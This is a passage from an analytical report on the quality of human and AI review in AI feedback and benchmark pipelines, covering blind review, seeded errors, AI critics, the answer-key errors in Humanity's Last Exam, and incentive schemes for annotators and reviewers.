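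Hiding the proposal keeps the error rate at 3.52 per cent, however inclined the reviewers are to copy. It doesn't remove the errors they share, which account for one percentage point of that figure (a tenth of tasks, on a tenth of which everyone is wrong). The 80 per cent copying rate is an assumption, but the arithmetic would be the same for human reviewers who copied that often.

A vendor can estimate how often its reviewers copy the writer's answer by asking them for a private verdict, then showing them the answer and letting them change their minds. In one of Wang's simulations with heavy copying, a team that used these paired verdicts to choose its review arrangements got 1.77 per cent of decisions wrong, compared with 9.82 per cent for a team that had the same records but assumed nobody copied. In five of six simulated settings, though, the paired verdicts cost more than they gained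 over a fixed rule of using three blind reviewers, so it may be more sensible to make some reviews blind and skip the paired verdicts.

### Judging before seeing the answer

With blind review, the reviewer of the loan item would reach $1,080 before the writer's 1.8 years had a chance to seem plausible.

When labels are short, having reviewers label the item themselves before they see the first worker's answer adds almost no time. In a study by Kutlu and colleagues, crowd workers rated web pages about as quickly as they reviewed other people's ratings. Reviewers miss only the benefit of the first worker's evidence, which the vendor can show them afterwards.

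Blind review is harder to justify when it takes much longer than ordinary review. Suppose an ordinary review takes ten minutes and catches 60 per cent of errors. Even a blind review that caught every error would catch fewer per hour if it took more than about 17 minutes. But if anchored reviewers catch only 25 per cent in ten minutes, a blind review that catches 75 per cent can take up to 30 minutes and still catch at least as many per hour. Both limits leave out false corrections. The vendor therefore needs to know what share of errors its ordinary reviews catch before it can decide whether to use blind review.

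Blind review also produces disagreements that somebody has to settle, because the reviewer's answer may be the wrong one. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had two groups of people decide independently whether AI-written research reports and records of coding work met particular rubric criteria. The groups agreed on 90.4 per cent of 2,458 cases, which left about 236 to recheck. The annotation took about 500 person-hours, or 12 minutes a case, although each case needed only a yes-or-no answer.

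Blind review takes less work if it hides only the part that decides whether the item is right. For an interest calculation, the reviewer could enter their own figure, let software compare it with the writer's, and then read the rest normally. Hiding the whole answer makes most sense for second reviews of risky items, because any remaining errors have already got past someone who saw the answer.

### Asking for a reason or a label

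An "approve" button makes agreement the easiest option. *Project KALEIDOSCOPE* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for testing public-sector chatbots in Singapore. An AI judge proposes a label for each answer and highlights the relevant claims, but the human reviewer has to choose from the full list of labels instead of approving or rejecting the proposed one.

Requiring reviewers to select a label instead of pressing an approve button adds only a few seconds per judgement, but it may not achieve much, because reviewers can still see the proposed label and pick it without thinking. Tan and colleagues adopted the rule to reduce automation bias but did not compare it with an approve button. In their three-week pilot, eight people reviewed about 40 outputs. Five of the six who answered a questionnaire found the system more efficient, but that doesn't show whether the rule helped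 them find errors.

Requiring reviewers to state a reason demands more of them. Having to supply a quotation made Kutlu and colleagues' judges much more accurate, and a vendor could similarly ask reviewers for the recalculated figure, the sentence in a source, or the line of the guideline that applies. "Looks correct" should not count. Reviewers should hardly be able to supply the reason without doing the check, and an auditor must be able to verify it in less time than a new review would take.

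For a long item, a reviewer might spend an extra two or three minutes writing this down. An extra two minutes per item would cut a reviewer's pace from six reviews an hour to five, so the catch rate would have to rise from 60 to 72 per cent for the vendor to catch as many errors in the same time. Reviewers can also paste in a reason that a chatbot wrote, which weakens the method wherever the reason is only prose.

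The writer's explanation can make errors harder for the reviewer to find. A fluent argument for a wrong answer can also anchor the reviewer, who may check that each step sounds right without asking whether the first step is true. It is therefore better to show the explanation after the reviewer has formed a view of the answer.

### Planting errors to test reviewers

Unlike these remedies, seeded errors let the vendor measure how many errors a reviewer misses. The vendor should plant them in items it has confirmed to be sound. It should also include some sound items left unchanged, to detect reviewers who find every seeded error by objecting to everything.

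A useful estimate of a reviewer's catch rate needs a fair number of seeds. If a reviewer finds 12 out of 20, the measured rate is 60 per cent, but the true rate could easily be from 39 to 78 per cent. With 60 found out of 100, the range narrows to 50 to 69 per cent, but at six items an hour, 100 seeded items take nearly 17 hours to review. A vendor might pool the results for a whole team when it wants a precise figure and use individual results only to spot someone who finds almost nothing.

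Seeded errors also have to resemble real ones. In the earlier example, reviewers catch 90 per cent of easy errors and 30 per cent of hard ones, and real errors are split evenly between the two, so the true catch rate is 60 per cent. If 80 per cent of the seeds are easy, perhaps because typing mistakes are easier to invent, the test will show 78 per cent. The best source of seeds is a file of errors that reviewers missed and somebody later confirmed. Seeds can't test for a faulty guideline when the person planting them believes the guideline is correct.

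Seeded errors may also keep reviewers alert. When writers get 3 per cent of items wrong, a reviewer who opens six an hour meets an error about once every five and a half hours, which does little to keep the reviewer suspicious. With five seeded items added to every 100 real ones, the reviewer would meet an error about once every two hours. The reviewer has to know that seeds exist but be unable to recognise them, so the vendor must keep replacing them. The vendor also has to remove every seed before delivery to avoid adding errors to the data.

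### AI critics

An AI critic points out suspected faults in an item for the reviewer to investigate. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe the best-known early example, OpenAI's CriticGPT, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained it to criticise computer code, partly on programs into which contractors had inserted bugs. It caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, and people preferred its critiques to human ones in 63 per cent of cases where the bugs had occurred naturally. It also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with the critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone, with fewer false alarms.

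Models have since become much better at this kind of checking. Peng and colleagues tested 18 of them in 2026 on the rubric criteria described above. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's success rate on criteria that the work met and its success rate on criteria that the work failed. A model that always answered "met" would score 50 per cent.

| | Human annotators | Best model |
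|---|---|---|
| Research reports | 94.5% | 94.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) |
| Records of coding work | 90.5% | 89.4% (GPT-5.4) |

The best models roughly equalled trained annotators, though the comparison slightly favours the humans because the answer key was based on their labels. Where both groups of people made the same mistake, nobody rechecked the case, so the key is wrong. The criteria were also unusually clear because the researchers had removed about 6 per cent of them as ambiguous or impossible to verify. Scores varied a lot between models, and several were in the 70s on coding records, where the relevant evidence may be spread over tens of thousands of words.

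These results are for AI judges working alone, so they don't show how much a reviewer improves after reading a judge's verdict. That depends on whether the reviewer investigates the verdict. Suppose a judge flags 90 per cent of wrong items and 10 per cent of sound ones. In a batch of 1,000 with 200 errors, it flags 260 items, and 69 per cent of the flags are justified. In a batch of 1,000 with only 30 errors, it flags 124 items, of which 97 are sound. A reviewer who trusted the judge and changed every flagged item could leave the second batch with about 100 errors instead of 30.

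If reviewers also check less carefully when the critic finds nothing, they'll miss the 20 unflagged errors in the first batch. As with the writer's answer, it helps to have reviewers record a first judgement before seeing the critic's comments. It also helps to send some unflagged items to people who don't know the critic found nothing in them.

How the vendor sets up the critic affects its accuracy. Both Peng and colleagues and Tan and colleagues found that a model judged less accurately when it had to check several criteria at once. Checking each criterion separately takes more model calls and so costs more. Taking a majority vote among repeated judgements also costs more, and each extra vote helps less. Tan and colleagues compared each judge with human labels before using it, but they set the pass mark at the score that random guessing would get if two labels were equally common. A vendor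 that relies on a critic should set a considerably higher pass mark.

Several critics may also make the same errors. In one comparison, Wang assumes that humans have a 20 per cent error rate, AI agents have a 10 per cent error rate, and a human judgement costs four times as much. If the agents err independently, the best arrangement within the budget is an AI proposer with six blind AI reviewers. If they all share the same errors, the best arrangement is a human proposer and one blind AI reviewer, with a second human to settle disagreements. Humans are then worth the extra cost, despite being less accurate, because they make different mistakes from the agents.

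### Two rounds of review for Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. HLE is used to test models, not to supply training feedback, but its writers and reviewers had much the same jobs as those in a feedback pipeline, and outsiders have checked the results.

Nearly 1,000 specialists, mostly academics and people with advanced degrees, contributed questions. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the organisers' paper published in *Nature*, each submission had to include an answer and a detailed rationale. The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 $500 each. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author.

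Software tested each question on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1, before a person saw it. A question with a short written answer went forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could go forward if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

Reviewers with graduate degrees then chose questions to review in their own fields. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews meant to help the author improve it. In the second, organisers and reviewers they had trained approved the best questions. The organisers drew the public set and a private one from the roughly 6,000 candidates that remained.

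The reviewers' instructions for *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) called for precise questions with a single objectively correct answer, but reviewers did not have to verify a rationale in full if that would take more than five minutes. Verifying the rationale for a question designed to defeat the best AI models would usually take longer. Second-round reviewers could also see the first round's feedback, so their approval was not independent of it.

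Reviewers therefore faced all the pressures to accept an answer: it came finished with an argument attached, they had a short time limit, its author might be one of the few people who knew the subject, and there was another tier of review before or after theirs. The five-minute rule was an understandable compromise, because solving 13,000 questions from scratch would have taken an enormous amount of expert time. But it meant that both rounds of review mostly checked whether the question was suitable and did not reliably check whether the answer was true.

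### A filter that lets wrong answers through

The model check made the reviewers' job harder than it looked. An AI model's answer can differ from the answer key because the question is difficult or because the key is wrong, and the filter does not separate the two cases.

Suppose writers submit 1,000 questions, 5 per cent of which have wrong answer keys, and a filter rejects any question where the models' answer matches the key. The models match the key on 80 per cent of the 950 questions with correct keys and 2 per cent of the 50 with wrong keys. The filter therefore passes 190 questions with correct keys and 49 with wrong keys, so 20.5 per cent of the 239 questions that reach reviewers have wrong keys.

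In general, if w is the share of submissions with wrong keys, and models match a share a of the sound keys and b of the wrong ones, then

share wrong after the filter = w(1 − b) / [w(1 − b) + (1 − w)(1 − a)]

Better models make the problem worse, because they remove more of the sound questions and hardly any of the wrong ones. With w at 5 per cent and b at 2 per cent:

| Sound keys that the models match | Questions reaching reviewers, per 1,000 | Share of those that are wrong |
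|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 5% |
| 50% | 524 | 9% |
| 80% | 239 | 21% |
| 95% | 97 | 51% |

Reviewers who caught 60 per cent of errors and introduced errors into 3 per cent of sound items would reduce the share of wrong items from 20.5 per cent to 10.6 per cent. If a five-minute limit led them to catch only 20 per cent of errors but they introduced none, 16 per cent of items would still be wrong, more than three times the writers' original error rate.

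These inputs are invented, and nobody has published the share of wrong keys among HLE submissions, but the organisers' counts suggest a similar effect. About 19 per cent of logged attempts passed the filter. If nearly every wrong key got through, the filter multiplied the share of wrong keys by about five. The logged attempts may include several versions of the same question, since question writers could revise and try again. Revision could also add errors, because someone who keeps altering a question until the models fail may stop at the change that made the key wrong.

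Feedback pipelines apply the same filter whenever a customer asks contractors for prompts that its model cannot handle. The filter discards the questions whose keys are most likely to be correct. In the example, 760 of the 761 rejected questions had sound keys, so a match between model and key almost guaranteed that the key was right. A vendor can look for errors in the remaining questions by checking how the models fail. If the models disagree with each other, the question may simply be hard. If several agree on an answer that differs from the writer's, an expert should solve the question without seeing either answer.

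### Four estimates of HLE's error rate

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, tested its agents on HLE and found some of the questions puzzling. It then used human experts and its own tools to check the text-only chemistry and biology questions, and found published evidence that directly contradicted the answers to 29 ± 3.7 per cent of them.

One question asked how long a single-dose ampoule can be used after it is punctured in a sterile environment, and the answer key gave one hour. FutureHouse, supported by an independent expert, read the pharmacy standard as setting that limit for vials and requiring staff to use ampoules immediately. A widely available set of slides makes the wrong answer look correct, so a reviewer with five minutes and a search engine could have confirmed it. Another question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002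 and expected oganesson, an artificial element of which scientists have made only a handful of atoms. Oganesson may be a solid rather than a gas, and geochemists don't count it as part of the Earth's matter. FutureHouse blamed the requirement that questions defeat AI models for encouraging trick questions like this.

The organisers arranged their own check and got lower figures.

| Figure | Questions | What it counts |
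|---|---|---|
| 29% | Chemistry and biology, text only | Published evidence directly conflicts with the answer |
| 25% | A biology, chemistry and health subset | At least one expert disagrees with the answer |
| 18% | The same subset | Experts still disagree after a review involving several of them |
| 15.4% | The whole public set, estimated from a sample | Disagreement after auditors, authors and organisers had discussed the errors that auditors flagged |

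The *Nature* version attributes much of the gap between 29 and 18 per cent to the number of reviewers. In several cases, one expert knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that confirmed the answer but that the others had missed. Counting every objection, even from a single reviewer, raises the organisers' figure from 18 to 25 per cent, which accounts for seven of the 11 percentage points. The two checks also used different sets of questions.

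The organisers' other explanations are weaker. They point out that some answers come from contributors' unpublished laboratory experience, which outsiders cannot confirm from the literature. Some of those answers may be right, but a reviewer could not have confirmed them either. The organisers also say that some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible option, while outside reviewers looked for an answer that was true without qualification. That is a fair defence of those questions, though the instructions called for objectively correct answers.

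None of the four figures is an exact count of wrong answer keys, because published papers can be mistaken and an expert who disagrees with a key may be wrong. FutureHouse's ± 3.7 covers statistical uncertainty but not mistakes of judgement by its experts or software. The 15.4 per cent comes from a much smaller audit, in which students at leading US universities solved sampled questions in full. If the sample was 200 questions, as in the *Nature* version, the statistical margin of error is about five percentage points either way. Even so, by the lowest estimate, roughly one question in seven remained in dispute after a difficulty filter, two rounds of expert review and an audit.

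### What was corrected later

The organisers knew that reviewers hadn't verified every rationale, so after the release in January 2025 they paid the public to report errors. They checked each report by hand, asking the original author where appropriate. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*, the scheme ran until 21 March, and on 3 April the organisers finalised a set of 2,500 questions, having replaced those they had removed. FutureHouse did its check after this clean-up. It then released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of questions that both people and AI had validated, as The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* also reported. The organisers added their 18 per cent figure to the preprint in September 2025 and promised a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling.

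The most thorough revision came from the Chinese company Alibaba. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, sorted all 2,500 questions into three groups:

- 668 were sound as they stood.
- 1,143 had flaws that the team could repair.
- 689 remained uncertain, often because settling them would take specialist knowledge or sources that the team lacked.

The 1,143 repairs cover more than wrong answers, since a repair might add a missing assumption to the question or fix a faulty step in the rationale. The team was also strict about which questions it accepted unchanged, and its uncertain group included questions from fields where correctness is hard to establish.

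Its procedure combined several of the remedies above. Outside experts judged the question, answer and rationale separately. AI models attempted each question eight times, and software compared their answers with the key. The team used the rationale only as a clue to possible contradictions. Two expert teams then made repairs independently, each correcting the question first, then the solution and finally the answer, and a third group chose or combined their versions. This took far more labour than five minutes a question, and more than a quarter of the set still remained unsettled.

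Eight leading models scored an average of 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised benchmark. On questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points. If those questions account for the whole overall gain, they make up between about a sixth and a third of the set, consistent with the earlier estimates. The gain is only partly independent evidence, because the team consulted AI answers when deciding what to repair, and revising the answer key towards the models' answers will raise their scores. Some of the team also build Alibaba's Qwen models.

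Zhai and colleagues also found that the models' confidence was strongly associated with errors in the question or answer key. The original filter had treated a model's failure as a sign of a good question, but when a model was confident in an answer marked wrong, that was often a reason to check the key.

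## Setting pay and scores so that careful work pays

Reviewers may skim if skimming pays better than careful reading, even if they judge blind and know about seeded errors. Writers may also rush if rushing pays better. Vendors pay by the item or the hour and score people on speed, acceptance and agreement, all of which can rise without the work improving. A vendor therefore needs to work out the easiest way to satisfy each of its rules, because some contractors will find it.

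### How people at each tier game their scores

When pay and scores reward speed, the simplest option for writers is to hurry. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 69 per cent of respondents had to meet average times for their tasks, and more than half of those thought the times were often too short for accurate work. A contractor on Google projects recalled the head of the rating work telling staff, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job". A worker for another vendor, Telus, described being paid for five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, though the video might last three hours.

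Such a rule penalises care. At the survey's median wage of $15 an hour, a rater who spends ten minutes on a five-minute task effectively earns $7.50 an hour. Time limits also affect which tasks people do. More than 60 per cent of respondents at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because the time was too short, and 33 per cent did so every week.

Writers can also save time by reusing a rubric that has passed review, keeping its easy criteria, such as "states the answer clearly", and changing only the numbers. Each rubric looks acceptable alone, and the repetition is obvious only when someone compares many items by the same writer. Writers can save even more time by having a chatbot write the item.

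A subtler method is to write what reviewers like. If long, confident explanations tend to pass, writers will produce more of them, whether or not they are better. This is hard to distinguish from learning the job, especially when the standard is vague and writers have little to go on except what passed last time. Half of the survey's respondents called the metrics for staying in good standing somewhat unclear, and another 36 per cent called them very unclear.

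Reviewers who earn a fixed amount per item earn the most by approving everything quickly. At $2.50 an item, a reviewer who spends ten careful minutes on each earns $15 an hour, while one who spends a minute on each earns $150. Writers also don't complain about approvals. Paying reviewers for each fault they report encourages them to report faults that aren't there, because they can always call a sound answer incomplete or object to its tone. An auditor whose score depends on agreement with other auditors can score well by giving the verdict the others are most likely to give, which is usually a pass.

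Managers have targets too. The Outlier contractor who had a business answer marked down by a non-expert said managers often avoided the work of a proper appeal. They told contractors that it was "a numbers game" and that they should raise their average by doing more good work.

Contractors may also cooperate. A writer and a reviewer who know each other can agree that the reviewer will pass everything, and writers can warn one another about gold items. In *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations*, de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues (2017) point out that workers can identify gold items by comparing assignments. If each ordinary task goes to only one person, a task that two people have seen is probably a gold item. Workers can then answer the gold items carefully and rush the rest.

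One contractor who had worked on models for various AI companies told Cox that they had either chosen between answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one, sometimes to sabotage the training. Suppose that careful raters prefer the better of two answers 80 per cent of the time. The better answer then wins 78.5 per cent of comparisons if 5 raters in 100 choose at random, and 76 per cent if those five always choose the worse answer. The contractor doubted that one person among hundreds made much difference, and these figures suggest that the contractor was right.

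Pay rules have less effect on a saboteur than on a rater in a hurry. A rater who chooses at random will fail about half of the gold comparisons. A saboteur has to read both answers to know which is worse, so they can choose the right one when they recognise a gold comparison.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose that carelessness saves a writer $4 worth of time per task and raises the chance of an error by 40 percentage points, from 10 to 50 per cent. The vendor checks one task in ten and charges a penalty for each error it finds. If the checker misses nothing, carelessness adds 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 penalties per task, so it stops paying once the penalty exceeds $4/0.04, or $100. If the checker catches only 60 per cent of errors, the penalty has to be $167. In general,

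penalty needed = saving / (coverage × catch rate × rise in the chance of an error)

Ten reviewers could manage only 2.5 per cent coverage for 800 writers. At that rate, the same checker would need a $667 penalty for each error found.

Few contractors would accept fines like these. At $15 an hour, $167 is more than 11 hours' pay, and the vendor might struggle to collect it. Refusing to pay for the faulty task is easier but a much weaker deterrent. If the task pays $10, withholding the money removes the gain from carelessness only if a perfect checker looks at every item. Careful writers would also be fined, because they still get 10 per cent of their tasks wrong. The $167 fine would cost them an average of $1 per task, but most would pay nothing for weeks and then lose more than a day's wages.

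The threat of losing future work usually deters carelessness when a fine cannot. Suppose the vendor drops any writer with three confirmed errors in 100 tasks, and still checks a tenth of the work and catches 60 per cent of the errors in what it checks. A careless writer has a 58 per cent chance of being dropped and a careful one about 2 per cent. Carelessness saves the writer $400 over those 100 tasks but raises the chance of being dropped by 56 percentage points, so it doesn't pay if the future work is worth more than about $720 to the writer. That is less than two weeks' earnings at the survey's median wage and median week of 29 paid hours, which come to $435 a week.

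The threat is much weaker for a writer whose project is about to end or who has a second account ready. Careful writers can also fail the three-error test. One who completes 1,000 tasks faces it ten times and has about a one in five chance of failing at least once.

In the union survey, 31 per cent of respondents had been suspended, and 88 per cent of those received no pay during the suspension. A former Outlier contractor was suspended for three months until a manager stepped in, and concluded that an automated flag had been the only reason. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025) says the report combines the survey with 15 in-depth interviews, so individual stories like this one don't show how many suspensions are mistaken. But a penalty deters carelessness only if careless people are more likely to receive it. If suspensions look random to contractors, they add fear without giving anybody much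 reason to take more care.

### Paying for checks when errors are rare

A vendor can offer a bonus instead of threatening a fine. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyses a contract that pays annotators a base rate plus a bonus if their answers to gold items pass a statistical test. Because annotators know about the test and adjust their effort to it, adding gold items helps less than standard statistical theory would suggest. With n gold items, the loss from being unable to observe effort shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) rather than exponentially, so quadrupling the number of gold items cuts that loss by only slightly more than half.

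The analysis implies that gold items should have nearly certain answers and look like ordinary tasks. Certainty matters especially for preferences, because two careful people can disagree about which of two good answers is better. In an experiment on Prolific, gold items chosen this way revealed more about annotators' behaviour than the usual attention checks, which tell people to select a particular answer. However, comparisons with nearly certain answers tend to be easy, so an annotator can pass the test and still put little thought into close comparisons.

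Reviewers need a different test, because someone who approves everything will score well on gold items that are already correct. Suppose that a careful review takes $2.50 worth of time and catches 60 per cent of errors, and the vendor pays a bonus for every item that is correct afterwards. If writers get 20 per cent of items wrong, careful review changes the result for 12 items in 100, so the bonus must be at least $21 to make the reviewer's time worthwhile. If writers get only 3 per cent wrong, the bonus must be at least $139, and the vendor would owe it on nearly every item.

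In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove that no payment rule based only on accuracy avoids this problem. As errors become rare, the pay needed to sustain any given level of effort grows without limit. Their model covers people who check an AI system's suggestions, but a reviewer whose human writers are very reliable has the same reason to approve work without reading it.

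Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers a bonus for catching seeded errors. If 5 per cent of the items contain a seeded error and the reviewer catches 60 per cent of them, a bonus of $83 per catch covers the effort of reading carefully. The vendor pays the bonus on three items in 100, an average of $2.50 per item, however good the writers are. But the model leaves out false corrections, so the vendor would also have to deduct money when a reviewer objects to an item it knows is sound.

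### Passing the incentive down a hierarchy

All of these schemes require somebody trustworthy to prepare or check the test items. de Alfaro and colleagues asked how much of that work a growing workforce needs. In their model, a worker chooses an error rate e and spends effort worth f(e) on each task to achieve it, with each further reduction costing more than the last. The worker does k tasks. With probability p, a supervisor checks one of them and imposes a penalty C if it is wrong. The worker will keep the error rate below a target ε if

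p > −f′(ε)k / C

Here −f′(ε) is the cost of reducing the error rate slightly further once it has reached the target. In the earlier example, reducing it by 40 percentage points costs $4, or $10 per 100 points. A worker who does ten tasks and is certain to have one of them checked must therefore face a penalty of more than $100, as before.

The required probability doesn't depend on the number of workers, so the number of checks grows with the workforce. If one check per worker is enough, 800 workers need 800 checks and 8,000 workers need 8,000, so a single supervisor soon runs out of time.

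The proposed solution is a tree with the supervisor at the top. Everyone does the same kind of task, and each person shares exactly one task with each person directly below. Nobody knows which tasks are shared. Software compares the two answers, and if they differ, the lower worker is penalized. With ten people directly under each person, the three levels below the supervisor have 10, 100 and 1,000 workers. The supervisor still does only ten tasks. The 1,000 people at the bottom complete 10,000 tasks, and everyone above them repeats a total of 1,110, so the checking adds about 11 per cent to the work.

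One might expect the incentive to fade on the way down, because the people doing the checking make mistakes too. If the person above is wrong 10 per cent of the time, a correct answer has a 10 per cent chance of drawing a penalty. A wrong answer has a 90 per cent chance, assuming that two people who are both wrong give the same answer. Making an error thus raises the chance of a penalty by 80 percentage points instead of 100, and the penalty has to rise from $100 to $125 to compensate. The general condition is

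C ≥ −f′(ε)k / (1 − 2ε)

A penalty of $125 is then enough at every level. The supervisor is reliable, so the top ten workers keep their error rates below 10 per cent. Their accuracy gives the next 100 workers enough reason to do the same, and so on to the bottom. The allowance for the checker's mistakes doesn't grow from one level to the next.

If the penalty is too small, errors can grow with depth. De Alfaro and colleagues prove this with an example in which each halving of the error rate takes a worker the same additional effort. The table applies their formula to two penalties, one a third lower than the other.

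| Level below the supervisor | Error rate with the larger penalty | Error rate with the smaller penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 15.0% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 21.4% |
| 3 | 13.3% | 26.3% |
| 4 | 13.6% | 31.6% |
| 5 | 13.8% | 40.7% |

With the larger penalty, the error rate levels off just below 14 per cent. With the smaller one, it still looks tolerable at the first level, but workers at the fifth level get 40 per cent of their tasks wrong. A customer who audits only the reviewers nearest the top would not notice the higher error rate further down.

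The scheme also requires workers to know which level they are on. Otherwise everyone might settle on the same answer to every task, because most people's answers would be compared with those of another worker who was also giving that answer. The ten workers who know that the supervisor is directly above them cannot rely on this, so they have to be accurate, and so do the people below them. It's better if workers don't know who checks them, since they might agree on answers privately if they did.

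### Applying the theorem to open-ended feedback

The proof assumes that the two people's answers can be compared directly. This holds for labels such as "harmful" or "harmless", and for parts of longer items, such as the $1,080 in the loan question. It doesn't hold for demonstrations or rubrics, since two good ones can differ in almost every line. de Alfaro and colleagues give essays as an example of work they cannot verify this way.

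In the version for numerical grades, the penalty is proportional to the square of the difference between the worker's grade and the superior's. Random variation in the superior's grades adds the same expected penalty whatever the worker does, so it does no harm. A consistent bias is harmful because workers have a reason to copy it. If superiors all grade warm answers one point too high, a worker minimises the penalty by doing the same. The theorem excludes this by assuming that biases average to zero across the workforce. A shared guideline or house style can easily violate that assumption, and workers then earn more by matching their superiors' taste.

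In the tree, the person above also does the task from scratch, but an ordinary reviewer starts from the writer's answer and often accepts it. Suppose a reviewer with a 10 per cent error rate accepts 80 per cent of answers without judging them, the copying rate in Wang's simulations. A wrong answer then has an 18 per cent chance of being penalised, and a correct answer has a 2 per cent chance. That difference is 16 percentage points, down from 80 when the reviewer judges every answer, so the penalty would have to rise from $125 to $625 to keep the same incentive. Having someone redo the task without seeing the writer's answer would also restore the incentive, but this is practical only for short tasks.

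The proof still holds if some workers can't meet the target, as long as the workforce is capable enough on average. A project that admits hundreds of unqualified people fails this condition, and those people would also be checking other people's work in the tree. The proof also doesn't cover private deals among workers. In the proof, each worker responds only to the expected penalty from the level above, but real contractors share chat groups and sometimes accounts.

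The result is also purely mathematical. De Alfaro and colleagues did not test whether people respond as the model predicts to a penalty from a stranger one level up. For a vendor, the result's most useful implications are that a small number of trusted checks can support a large hierarchy if the answers are comparable, and that penalties at the lower levels matter as much as those near the top.

### Paying people to agree

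Peer prediction pays people based on how their answers relate to their peers' answers, so it doesn't need a trusted supervisor. It appeals to vendors that collect opinions, because nobody can look up which of two poems is better. The simplest version, output agreement, pays two people when their answers match.

Suppose two people each judge whether a reply is harmful and earn $1 if they agree. If each is right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, they agree 68 per cent of the time and earn 68 cents on average, minus the value of their effort. If both always answer "harmless", they earn $1 every time without reading anything. de Alfaro and colleagues cite work showing that this kind of agreement can be stable and pay more than honest judging, and other work arguing that such equilibria are unavoidable in these schemes. But in their tree, the supervisor at the top can penalise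 answers given without reading.

More elaborate versions are designed to reward information instead of conformity. In the Bayesian truth serum, people give an answer and also predict how common each answer will be. They score well if their own answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. Honest answering is then the equilibrium with the highest payoff. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents both this method and output agreement as ways to obtain truthful subjective judgements for RLHF when there is no observable truth. But the method depends on contractors understanding the scoring rule or at least trusting it, and many already find much simpler metrics unclear.

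### Double-blind review in Crowd Guilds

In *Crowd Guilds*, Whiting, Gamage and colleagues (2017) built a hierarchy in which reviews decided people's status. Members started at level 1. The system randomly selected about one in ten of each member's completed tasks and sent it to someone one level higher, keeping both people anonymous to each other. The reviewer suggested improvements and rated the work on a four-point scale, from below the worker's current level to good enough for two levels up. The average of ten reviews determined whether the worker moved up or down. A 10 per cent charge on earnings was meant to pay for the reviewing.

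Because tasks were sampled at random, workers could not save their effort for the ones that counted. To restrain unfair reviewers, the system also let any member, including the lowest-ranked, judge some of the reviews. A reviewer who marked everyone down could therefore lose standing too.

In a two-week experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 300 Mechanical Turk workers to a guild or a control group. Both groups reviewed one another's work, but in the control group the ratings did not affect anyone's level and workers never received the feedback. The researchers measured accuracy with gold items. The correlation between workers' average ratings and their accuracy was 0.36 in the guild. In the control group it was 0.18, which was not statistically significant. Workers' approval rates on Mechanical Turk did not predict accuracy.

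A correlation of 0.36 is modest, since ratings accounted for about 13 per cent of the variation in accuracy. The gap between 0.36 and 0.18 could also be due to chance, because the researchers evaluated only 104 workers in the guild. The evidence that the guild's reviewers were stricter is much firmer. They gave an average rating of 2.5, compared with 3.0 in the control group. Whiting and colleagues attribute this to people taking ratings more seriously when they determine somebody's level.

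Reviewers can also game the system by being strict. One guild member complained that reviewers were "overly judgmental in order to show that they deserve to be in Level 2". The better correlation suggests that this did not ruin the ratings, but the correlation would not show whether reviewers marked everyone down equally. The guild also set its own standards, with no trusted supervisor at the top. If the two members who reached level 4 had shared a misconception, members at the levels below would have had an incentive to adopt it.

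### CHAI's sliding pay scale

A more recent project tied pay directly to reviewers' corrections. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CHAI, a system for producing detailed video captions. A model drafts each caption, and the writer, a trained contractor, explains what is wrong until the model produces an accurate version. A reviewer then checks every critique and caption and fixes what the writer missed. The project had about 20 writers and 8 reviewers.

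Writers earned a base of $30 for writing the 50 captions in a set of ten videos. They lost money if their accuracy on any task fell too low and gained $5 if it was high on every task. Reviewers' pay moved in the opposite direction to writers' pay.

| Writer's accuracy | Writer earns | Reviewer earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% on every task | $35 | $15 | $50 |
| Above 70% on every task | $30 | $20 | $50 |
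| 70% or lower on some task | $25 | $25 | $50 |
| 50% or lower on some task | $20 | $30 | $50 |
| 30% or lower on some task | $15 | $35 | $50 |

The total is always $50, so every dollar a writer loses goes to the reviewer. It makes sense to pay reviewers more for bad work because it takes longer to correct. If they earned a flat $15 a set, they would make the most per hour by approving everything. Because the total is fixed, a writer and a reviewer cannot increase their joint pay by misreporting the score, although they could still both skip the work and share the $50.

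Reviewers may over-correct, because their findings help to determine the accuracy figure that sets their own pay. If a "task" here means one of the five kinds of caption, with ten of each in a set, a reviewer who reports three faults instead of one in a task earns $25 instead of $15. Some judgements are close enough to make this tempting, such as whether a slight shake counts as camera movement.

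CHAI has several safeguards against this. Writers can see how reviewers changed their work and can appeal to the managers, who are the project's researchers. Reviewers lose money when they turn out to be wrong. Managers also check reviewers' work at random, make them redo a batch if it has major problems, and suspend them after three such incidents.

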